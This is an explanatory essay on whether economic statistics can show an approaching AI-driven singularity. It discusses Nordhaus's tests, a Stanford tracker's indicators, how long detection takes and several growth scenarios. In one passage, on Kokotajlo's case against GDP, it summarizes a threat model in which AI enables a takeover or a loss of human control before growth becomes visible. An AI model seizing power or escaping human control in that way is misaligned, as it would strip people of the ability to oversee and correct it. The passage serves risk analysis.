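An investor who thinks long-term interest rates are too low could bet that long-term bonds will lose value. The bet would pay off only when other investors changed their minds, and a recession could cause large losses before then. An investor who expected extinction would gain little from winning. Even well-informed investors may therefore do little to correct the price, and bond yields could stay moderate until faster growth was already visible in output.

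## Combining the tests into a single verdict

Capital's share of income is at a record, productivity growth is ordinary, and real interest rates are high for reasons economists dispute. A single verdict requires a way to combine such mixed results. Nordhaus counted the positive tests and projected how long the variables in those tests would take to reach the levels in his simulation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab instead grades each statistic by how unusual it is for its own history. Both found little sign of an approaching singularity, but neither method estimates how probable one is.

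### Nordhaus's count

The 2017 revision ends with this summary:

| Test | Result | Time until singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous | No estimate |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative | No estimate |
| Rising capital share | Positive | 100 years, plus or minus 20 |
| Accelerating rise in the capital-output ratio | Negative | No estimate |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | More than 100 years |
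| Productivity growth that statistics miss | Negative | No estimate |

Nordhaus called the two positive results weak and put the singularity 100 years or more away. The first of his two estimates, 100 years for the capital share, looks like a mistake. That figure appears in his table, but his text projects that the share will reach 80% in the year 2100, which was 83 years away when he finished the revision in January 2017.

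The four-to-two score also depends on which tests are included. The 2015 draft had the same score with different tests. Nordhaus then removed two negative tests, on wages and the price of capital, and added one ambiguous and one negative test. Several of these results are not independent evidence. Slow wage growth largely explained the draft's negative result on capital prices, and wages tend to follow productivity. In the revision, the test for unmeasured growth only checks whether the productivity figures are reliable. Since a singularity could move the capital-output ratio in either direction, the case against an approaching singularity rests mostly on productivity.

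Counting positive results also gives every test equal weight, which doesn't match the model. If the elasticity of substitution stays below one, growth cannot accelerate in the model, however many other tests are positive. If the elasticity is above one, the other signs should appear eventually, so a negative result on one of those tests may only mean that the sign hasn't appeared yet.

Repeating the count with data from the 2020s gives about the same score. Capital's share has kept rising at nearly the rate Nordhaus projected, and information capital's share is on or slightly below his trend. Productivity growth has recovered only to its postwar average, the capital stock grew about as fast as output in 2025, and estimates of the elasticity are still split between values above and below one. The uncounted benefits of free AI services are too small to hide an acceleration.

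### How readers interpreted the result

The economist Robin Hanson took the 2015 draft as evidence against the model itself. In *Failed Singularity Model*, he pointed out that four of the model's six predictions had the wrong sign. The list did not even include the elasticity of substitution, which the best estimates put below one. He still thought the model set a good standard for future work and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fit the data better.

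Hanson's reading leads to a different conclusion from Nordhaus's. The negative tests suggest that a singularity is far off if the model is right. If it is wrong, they provide much less evidence about a singularity that arrives another way, such as through automated research.

Readers also disagreed about how much the results should change forecasts. In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the published article, one participant summarized the tests as showing that productivity was not accelerating and that the trends in capital and information technology were compatible with a singularity only after a century or more. Based on economic arguments of this kind, the participant would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, with a meaningful chance of an early one. Another participant thought Nordhaus himself would probably say less than 10%.

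The first participant objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about technology. In the discussion, his work was compared with a projection by David Roodman, who fitted a model with random shocks to the long-run history of economic output and made fewer assumptions about what drives growth. But the participant argued that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so some 40 years of relative stagnation should push Roodman's date back by at least 20 to 40 years.

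Readers should be cautious about Nordhaus's extrapolated dates, which could be wrong in either direction. He points out that labor productivity on an aircraft doubles when the number of pilots falls from two to one, but becomes infinite when it falls from one to zero. A trend measured while machines are still helping pilots could therefore badly underestimate the gain once machines replace them. He also cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which innovation keeps creating complex new tasks that people do better than machines. If new tasks appeared as fast as machines took over old ones, capital's share might stop rising long before 80%.

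### What the Transformation Tracker measures

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital in its tracker. These tests supply six of the tracker's twelve indicators, with two for productivity, one for the capital share and three for information capital. The lab dropped the capital-output ratio because its expected direction is ambiguous, and the other two tests because of measurement problems.

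The other six indicators are output growth, the ten-year real interest rate, growth in energy consumption, growth in electricity generation, and two versions of the network-adjusted capital share. The energy indicators are there because a rapidly growing stock of machines would probably need much more power, even if each machine became more efficient.

The lab prefers direct measures of economic impact to "more leading, speculative indicators." Interest rates are an exception, because they depend partly on what investors expect.

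### How the tracker grades an indicator

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab grades each indicator in five steps:

1. It converts shares to ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, a one-point rise counts for nearly five times as much at 5% as at 50%.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data from the start of the sample, usually 1997, through 2019. The model allows deviations from the trend to persist, so a high value tends to be followed by another high value.
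3. It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories and refits the model to each one. This takes account of uncertainty about the trend.
4. It simulates the years after 2019, with the trend held flat at its fitted level for 2010.
5. It compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the same average in the simulations.

If the actual value is at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations, the lab calls it contradictory evidence. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles it is neutral, from the 80th to the 95th it is mild evidence, and at the 95th or above it is strong evidence.

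The fourth step matters most. Suppose a share has a fitted level of 40% in 2010, and its yearly deviations from trend have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Leaving aside the conversion in the first step and uncertainty about the trend, mild evidence begins at about 40.8% and strong evidence at about 41.6%. If the share had been rising by 0.2 points a year and simply continued to do so, it would have these values:

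| Year | Share, % | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 40.0 | Neutral |
| 2015 | 41.0 | Mild |
| 2019 | 41.8 | Strong |
| 2026 | 43.2 | Strong |

The share reached the strong range three years before ChatGPT came out, with no change in the share's trend. If the lab had projected the share along its old trend instead of holding it flat, all four readings would be neutral, and only a faster rise would count as evidence.

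The lab chose the flat baseline so that a persistent trend would count as evidence and a falling indicator would have to recover lost ground before it is rated mild or strong. Information processing equipment shows the second effect. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), its share of equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 before recovering. Measured against a falling trend, even a much smaller recovery could have looked remarkable.

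Counting persistent trends is reasonable because Nordhaus's model predicts a long, slow rise in capital's share before growth takes off. But cheaper software, changes in accounting and growing market power can produce the same slow rise. A "strong" reading therefore means only that a statistic is unusually high by the standard of 2010, not that it is accelerating or close to the level at which a singularity would begin.

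The method is much more demanding for growth rates, because they vary so much from year to year. Suppose productivity growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Growth then counts as mild evidence from 3.3% and as strong evidence from 4.5%. Growth of 3%, the average during the boom of 1995–2004, would be graded neutral however long it lasted, because the method grades each year separately. A slow drift in a stable share can therefore count as stronger evidence than a sustained productivity boom.

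### The twelve readings

These are the readings that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published on July 1, 2026:

| Indicator | Evidence | Recent behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and research as a share of nonresidential fixed assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively outside its historical range |
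| Information processing equipment as a share of nonresidential equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising after a recovery since the pandemic |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
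| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest sector | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier peak |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Around average |

The lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." This is a judgment about the twelve readings together, because the published method has no formula for combining them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's later overview, *AI Economic Indicators*, includes survey data from July and reaches the same conclusion.

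The real interest rate was the only reading that changed between the lab's June and July editions. It was neutral in June, which made the count two strong, three mild and seven neutral. The lab described interest rates in the same words in both months. Because the categories have sharp boundaries, an indicator can change grade by moving from the 79th percentile to the 81st.

The description of what the tracker looks for changed more. In June, the lab was tracking explosive economic growth driven by AI. By July, it was tracking a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but in far less time. Its main example was an economy no longer limited by the need for labor. The twelve indicators and their cut-offs stayed the same. As of July, a working paper describing the method further was still forthcoming.

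### How many readings would be high by chance

By design, some indicators will read mild or strong even if nothing has changed. Each has a 20% chance of landing at or above the 80th percentile and a 5% chance of landing at or above the 95th. With twelve indicators, the average result would be:

| Evidence | Expected number if nothing has changed | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 |
| Mild | 1.8 | 4 |
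| Neutral | 7.2 | 6 |
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 |

The July readings are clearly higher than this. If the indicators were independent, six or more would read mild or strong only about 2% of the time, and two or more would read strong about 12% of the time. Taken literally, the 2% would be fairly good evidence that something has changed since 2010.

However, both strong readings are for shares that were already rising before modern AI, so they show only that the economy has changed since 2010. Four of the other ten indicators have mild readings. Chance alone would produce an average of two readings at mild or above, and four or more about 12% of the time.

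The indicators also overlap. Output growth feeds into both productivity measures, much primary energy goes to generating electricity, and a larger stock of software raises two of the three indicators of information capital. Overlap makes extreme results more common because indicators rise and fall together, although the expected number of mild or strong readings remains 2.4. For example, if the twelve indicators were four groups of three identical ones, six or more would read mild or strong 18% of the time instead of 2%. The actual overlap is less complete, so the probability for twelve stable indicators probably lies between those figures.

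Monthly updates create more chances for false alarms. Successive one-year averages share most of their data, so twelve updates amount to far fewer than twelve independent tests. Even so, some indicator is likely to cross a boundary in most years, and the crossing will attract more attention than the months without one.

### Inputs and results

The verdict depends more on which indicators are high than on how many. The AI investment boom alone could explain all four mild readings. Companies are buying more computers and software, data centers use electricity, and heavy borrowing can raise interest rates. All of this could happen even if the machines don't produce enough to justify their cost. The indicators that would show whether they do are output growth and the two measures of productivity, and all three are neutral.

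Soto and colleagues suggest reading public indicators of AI in this order: capabilities and costs, then investment and adoption by firms, then productivity and labor. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, first became better and cheaper, then attracted widespread investment, and only later produced measurable gains in productivity. Judging by the July readings, the United States is in the investment stage, which would be expected before an acceleration but also in the middle of an ordinary technology boom.

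More specific indicators could help separate the two. Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking AI capital's share of income and how fast its rental price (the cost of using it for a year) is changing. A rising share for AI capital would be more informative than a rising share for all capital, which includes the profits of oil companies and landlords. But national accounts do not yet measure AI capital well.

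The tracker also leaves out the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's own employment data, which might show machines replacing people before any national total does. The lab uses payroll records from 25,000 firms to compare occupations by their exposure to AI. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

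The decline for young workers is too small to move a national indicator. They made up 7.4% of employment in the sample, and the most exposed occupations made up 38.3%. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed jobs would be about 2.8% of all workers. A gap of 5.8 points for that group is less than 0.2% of total employment a year. The cause is also disputed. The lab cites Lambert and Schindler, who find that exposure to remote work can explain the fall in junior hiring.

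### Weighing the tests by what they can distinguish

It would be better to combine the tests by asking how much more likely each result is if a singularity is approaching than if it is not. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose capital's share would keep rising in 90% of economies approaching a singularity and in 60% of other economies. Observing a rise would then multiply the odds of an approaching singularity by 1.5. If productivity growth would look ordinary in 50% of economies approaching a singularity, because they were still at an early stage, and in 90% of the others, observing ordinary growth would multiply the odds by about 0.56.

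Someone who began with a 10% chance that a singularity was approaching and saw both results would end with a chance of about 8.5%, provided the two results were otherwise unrelated. The "strong" capital share and the "neutral" productivity growth would nearly cancel out. But productivity growth of 5% a year for several years might occur in half of the economies approaching a singularity and only 1% of the others, in which case that result alone would raise the chance from 10% to about 85%.

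The probabilities in this example are invented. Economists would have to get actual estimates from models, because there is no past singularity to learn from. Different models would give different weights to the same result, such as a flat capital share, so any single probability would depend on both the data and how much someone trusted each model.

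## How much warning the tests can give

A negative result counts against an approaching singularity only if the test would have turned positive by now. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is strong evidence against a singularity in 2046 if growth would pick up thirty years beforehand, but almost no evidence if it would pick up only two years beforehand. Nordhaus expected long notice, writing in the 2017 revision that the "euthanasia of the laboring classes," his phrase for capital taking nearly all income, "is far off and will flash warning signals."

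### Thirty years before a gradual singularity

His simulation supports this claim. We can use the model's equations to work backward from the point where growth passes 20% a year and capital's share passes 80%. The table uses his assumptions and one more, that machines never wear out.

| Years before growth passes 20% | Output growth, % a year | Wage growth, % a year | Capital's share of income |
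|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 45% |
| 30 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 58% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 8.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 72% |
| 0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 80% |

Thirty years before the singularity, the economy is already growing by 8% a year, which would be noticeable without a subtle test. Capital's share rises by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points a year throughout the half-century, 1.5 to 2 times the US rate since 2000.

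The amount of warning depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the model economy starts with a capital share of 40% and growth of 6.7%, the steady rate it would have with an elasticity of exactly one. Growth then passes 20% after about 40 years if the elasticity is 1.25, and after 22 years if it is 2.

In a more realistic case, information capital starts with only 5% of income, as in the slower version earlier. At an elasticity of 1.25, this economy takes 39 years to add one percentage point to its growth rate, and another 128 years to reach the 80% mark. At an elasticity of 2, the two periods are 16 and 51 years. Economists would still have plenty of warning after the first full point of extra growth, as long as they could detect it.

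### How long a change takes to stand out

Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with its trend. If the yearly figures have a standard deviation of s percentage points, an average over n years has a typical error of s ÷ √n. To limit false alarms to 5%, an economist should announce a rise only when the new average is at least 1.65 of these errors above the old one. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true rise has to be larger by another 0.84 errors, which makes about 2.5 in total. For a rise of d points, this gives

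years needed = (2.5 × s ÷ d)²

The square makes small changes very slow to detect, since a rise half as large takes four times as long.

Two papers give estimates of s that range from 1.3 to about 2 points. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, list yearly American figures for 1990–2003 with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. They also note that the standard deviation over the postwar period is about as large as the changes in trend in the 1970s and 1990s, or roughly 1.5 points. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, give nearly 4 points for annualized quarterly growth, which implies about 2 points for a full year if the quarters are independent. Because quarterly figures are so much noisier, using them does not shorten the wait much.

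| Rise in growth, points a year | Years needed if s = 1.3 | If s = 1.5 | If s = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 56 | 100 |
| 1 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

American labor productivity, for example, has grown 0.6 points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. With s at 1.5, confirming a rise of that size would take about 39 years of data, and only six and a half are available. The typical error of an average over six and a half years is also 0.6 points, so the pickup could easily be chance.

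Economists can learn more quickly by comparing industries, because each year then provides dozens of observations. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) compared industries over the period since late 2022 and found that productivity grew faster in those that had adopted more AI. But adoption explained little of the national pickup in productivity growth, and a small set of industries accounted for most of the gains.

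In practice the waits are longer than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that the old growth rate is known, and if economists have to estimate it from an equally short period, the wait doubles. It also assumes that growth jumps all at once. If growth rose by 0.1 points every year, the same test would need about 17 years, and by then growth would be 1.7 points higher than at the start.

Accepting more false alarms allows earlier detection. Under the Stanford tracker's "mild" grade, which one in five indicators reaches even when nothing has changed, detecting a one-point rise takes about 6 years instead of 14. But a government that acted on every such signal would often be responding to a change that hadn't happened.

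### How long earlier changes took to recognize

American productivity growth fell from about 3% a year to 1.5% in the early 1970s and returned to nearly 3% in the mid-1990s. By the formula, changes of that size take about six years to detect, and economists took nearly that long both times.

In 1970, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, estimated long-run productivity growth at 2.8%. It lowered the estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and her coauthors conclude that economists needed about five years to recognize the full size of the slowdown.

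Revisions to the data made the second change harder to see. The table compares the earliest estimate of each year's productivity growth with the estimate available in early 2004. The last column shows the Congressional Budget Office's long-run forecast from the start of the following year.

| Year | Earliest figure, % | Figure in early 2004, % | Next long-run forecast, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
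| 1996 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1998 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1999 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2000 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Revisions raised productivity growth for 1996 by 1.8 points, more than the change in trend that economists were trying to detect. In early 1997, the published data showed productivity slowing just as the boom was starting. In late 1999, statisticians changed how they measured output, which raised growth for past years too, and forecasts jumped a few months later. Revisions could also lower growth, and the figure for 2000 eventually fell from an unusually high 4.4% to an ordinary 2.8%.

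Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts of the period, including their turning points:

new estimate of the trend = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

If growth rose permanently from 2% to 5%, someone following this rule would put the trend at 3.4% after five years and 4.1% after ten. People would surely abandon the rule if growth reached 15%, but it describes how experts have responded to smaller changes. Investors interpret the same noisy data, and in the model that Edge and her coauthors built around this rule, long-term interest rates rise only gradually after productivity speeds up. Bond yields may therefore give less warning than they would if investors recognized the change immediately.

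#### Using other series

Kahn and Rich tried to detect changes in trend productivity growth sooner by adding data on pay and consumer spending. Over long periods, both should grow at the same rate as productivity, so a change that appears in all three series is more likely to be real. Their model assumes that trend growth is either 2.9% or 1.3% and estimates the probability of each. Using only the data available at the time, it would have detected the 1990s boom within two years. They found that productivity data alone did not provide enough evidence of such changes.

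The method did less well with the next change, the slowdown after 2004. From the middle of 2005, the model indicated that slow productivity growth was returning, because pay growth was weak. That signal faded after statisticians used better data to revise pay upward, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the trend remained strong. But the trend was weakening, as the model had first indicated. According to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017), productivity growth in the business sector averaged 3.22% a year in 1995–2004 and 1.33% in 2004–15.

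This approach would also have trouble with a singularity of the kind Nordhaus describes. Pay would grow more slowly than productivity as capital's share rose, so the series would no longer share a trend. A model built on the assumption that they do might classify fast productivity growth as temporary because pay growth was weak. The model also has no state with growth above 2.9%, and nobody can estimate such a state from American history.

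### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues estimate that by the start of 2030 AI will have raised American GDP by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4%, depending on the scenario, relative to an economy without it. They call these changes modest, substantial and extreme. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, and they say none of the three scenarios can be ruled out today.

Their figures for growth in the final year also show how far apart the scenarios are a year earlier, so they can help estimate when an economist could tell the scenarios from ordinary growth. Suppose GDP would otherwise grow by 2% a year from mid-2026, with a yearly standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Chance deviations accumulate, so after n years GDP is typically 1.5 × √n percent away from its expected path. The last two columns give the chance that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the difference from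 ordinary growth.

| Scenario | Growth in the year to 2030 | GDP gain, start of 2029 | GDP gain, start of 2030 | Chance of detection by 2029 | Chance of detection by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 13% | 14% |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 4.7% | 8.3% | 61% | 88% |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 16% | 32.4% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The modest scenario's extra 0.4 points of growth would have to continue for almost 90 years before the tests could confirm them. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary written for the public, also says that AI's effect would be hard to see in macroeconomic data in this scenario.

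The substantial scenario would probably become visible during 2029, unless a recession hid it. A downturn that left GDP 4% below trend would cancel nearly all of the scenario's GDP gain at the start of that year. Other statistics would not show much sooner whether the scenario was happening. In the scenario, labor's share of income falls by 3.9 points by 2030, but labor's share in nonfarm business fell by nearly two points in the past year alone, mostly because prices rose faster than pay. The scenario's unemployment rate of 4.6% would not be unusual.

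In the extreme scenario, the test would probably give its signal in 2028, only a year or two before growth reached 15%, whereas Nordhaus's simulation gives decades of notice. There would be little doubt about the cause, though, because pay would diverge between occupations more than it would in an ordinary boom or recession. Pay in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations ends up 34% higher.

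The scenarios differ in things economists can measure directly without waiting for GDP, such as which tasks AI can do, how many firms use it and how much time it saves. Korinek and his coauthors expect such data to show which scenario is under way. But *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 article about what AI means for monetary policy, says the evidence that would distinguish the possible paths is "years away." It adds that the greater AI's eventual effect, the less reliable the usual economic benchmarks will be during the transition.

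### If the change is sudden

All of these calculations assume that growth picks up gradually enough to show up in the data. In an online discussion of Nordhaus's article, one commenter objected that studying historical data missed the point, because if machines begin to improve themselves only after crossing some threshold of intelligence, the effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data." Another commenter did not expect current trends outside AI to be very informative.

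This is a serious objection to extrapolating capital's share to 2100. The earlier example of a robot that costs slightly too much to employ has the same structure. But the objection supports only the claim that a flat trend cannot rule out a sudden change. It gives no reason to expect one and does not imply that the economy would respond as quickly as the machines improved.

#### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

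Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, objects to relying on GDP for a different reason in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. His main concern is what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might require different capabilities and occur after different delays. He compares using GDP to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

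He describes several ways the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but might be worth the price to a political faction. Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take longer than seizing power, as Cortés did in Mexico in two years. Rival governments might also keep their best systems for themselves, so the technology would hardly affect output.

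His historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans. World output was still close to its old trend, and its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. An observer who relied on economic statistics would have noticed the change at least 150 years late.

But world output is a poor guide to what was happening in Europe. In the replies to the essay, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure, because growth should accelerate there first. He thinks most of his argument still applies, and he is right, because the delays he describes would also exist within a single country.

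By his argument, Nordhaus's tests could correctly detect an economic singularity and still be useless as a warning of an AI takeover. Someone worried about a takeover would do better to watch what AI systems can do and how much control people give them.

### If capabilities explode but growth does not

Moll and Imas, whose baseline is growth of 4 to 5% even with an explosion in AI capabilities, list five conditions for double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years, all of which they think must hold:

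- automation is fast and reaches the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce
- there are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it
- cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much economic value
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively

They concede that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce explosive growth from ordinary-looking numbers. But they question whether the real economy meets the conditions, because many jobs are messy, customers want human contact in some services, and certain physical inputs are scarce. They also recommend considering how large the economy would become at a given growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6%, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They have bet that real American GDP per person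 will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

The list is probably too strict. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and his coauthors, growth exceeds 15% although AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Nearly all of the growth comes from automating existing tasks and adding capital, so double-digit growth for a year or two does not require explosive research. Sustaining that rate might require it, because there are eventually no existing tasks left to automate. The first two conditions, which concern how far and how fast machines spread through ordinary work, matter most to the argument.

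Slow diffusion would make the tests more useful. An economist could confirm a rise to 4 to 5% growth, which is two to three points above normal, within about two to four years if it came all at once, and somewhat later if it built up gradually. But the result would not show whether an economy growing by 5% would stay there for decades, slow down as the American economy did after 2004, or go on to reach 20%. To find out, economists would have to test for a further rise and wait again for enough data.

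### What a longer history suggests

Nordhaus's productivity series begins in 1890. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE and found acceleration instead. Humanity's earliest economic doublings may have taken millennia, while the one before 2019 took 19 years. In Roodman's model, leaving aside random shocks and depreciation,

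growth rate ∝ (world output)^0.55

so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date, and the median date is 2047. Roodman does not take infinity literally. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse.

This path would also give warning. Thirty years before growth passed 20%, it would be about 4.7% a year, rising to 6.2% after ten years and 9.5% after twenty. Actual growth is already slower than this path implies. In 2019, the model's median estimate put infinity 28 years away, which corresponds to growth of about 6.5% a year, but world output grew by only 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. On this path, an economy growing by 3.7% a year is about 50 years from infinity.

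In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two coauthors fitted the same kind of curve to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?* suggests that population growth may have driven the historical economic acceleration, in which case the acceleration should not continue. More people had more ideas, better technology fed more people, and the cycle ended when richer families chose to have fewer children. AI could restart the cycle if machines did the work of additional researchers.

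The two studies disagree mainly because they cover different periods. Growth in American output per person has averaged a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and anyone who looks only at that period will expect it to continue. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists build it in, so theory gives no strong reason to trust the recent record over the longer one. His fit is a good argument against dismissing acceleration as absurd, but its forecast of when acceleration will happen has already begun to prove wrong.

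### Early and late tests

The table classifies the tests on the assumption that a singularity approaches gradually. "Early" means decades before growth passes 20%, and "late" means that much of the acceleration has already happened.

| Test | Timing | More prone to | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Early in theory | Both | Estimates are imprecise, and the elasticity can change suddenly |
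| Output and productivity growth | Late for small rises, quick for large ones | Misses | Yearly noise and revisions can hide a one-point rise for a decade or more |
| Capital's share of income | Early | False alarms | Profits, prices and accounting changes also raise it |
| Network-adjusted capital share | Fairly early | Misses | Industry accounts appear with a delay |
| Capital-output ratio | Unclear | Both | A singularity could move it in either direction |
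| Information capital's share of the stock | Early but slow | Misses | Computers lose value quickly, so their share stays small |
| Price of capital relative to wages | Fairly late | Misses | Property prices and hardware shortages can hide cheaper machines |
| Growth that statistics miss | No notice of its own | Misses | It detects only large errors in the productivity data |
| Data-center spending | Early | False alarms | Any investment boom looks similar at first |
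| Long-term real interest rates | Potentially the earliest | Both | Public borrowing can raise them, and doubt or unequal gains can hold them down |
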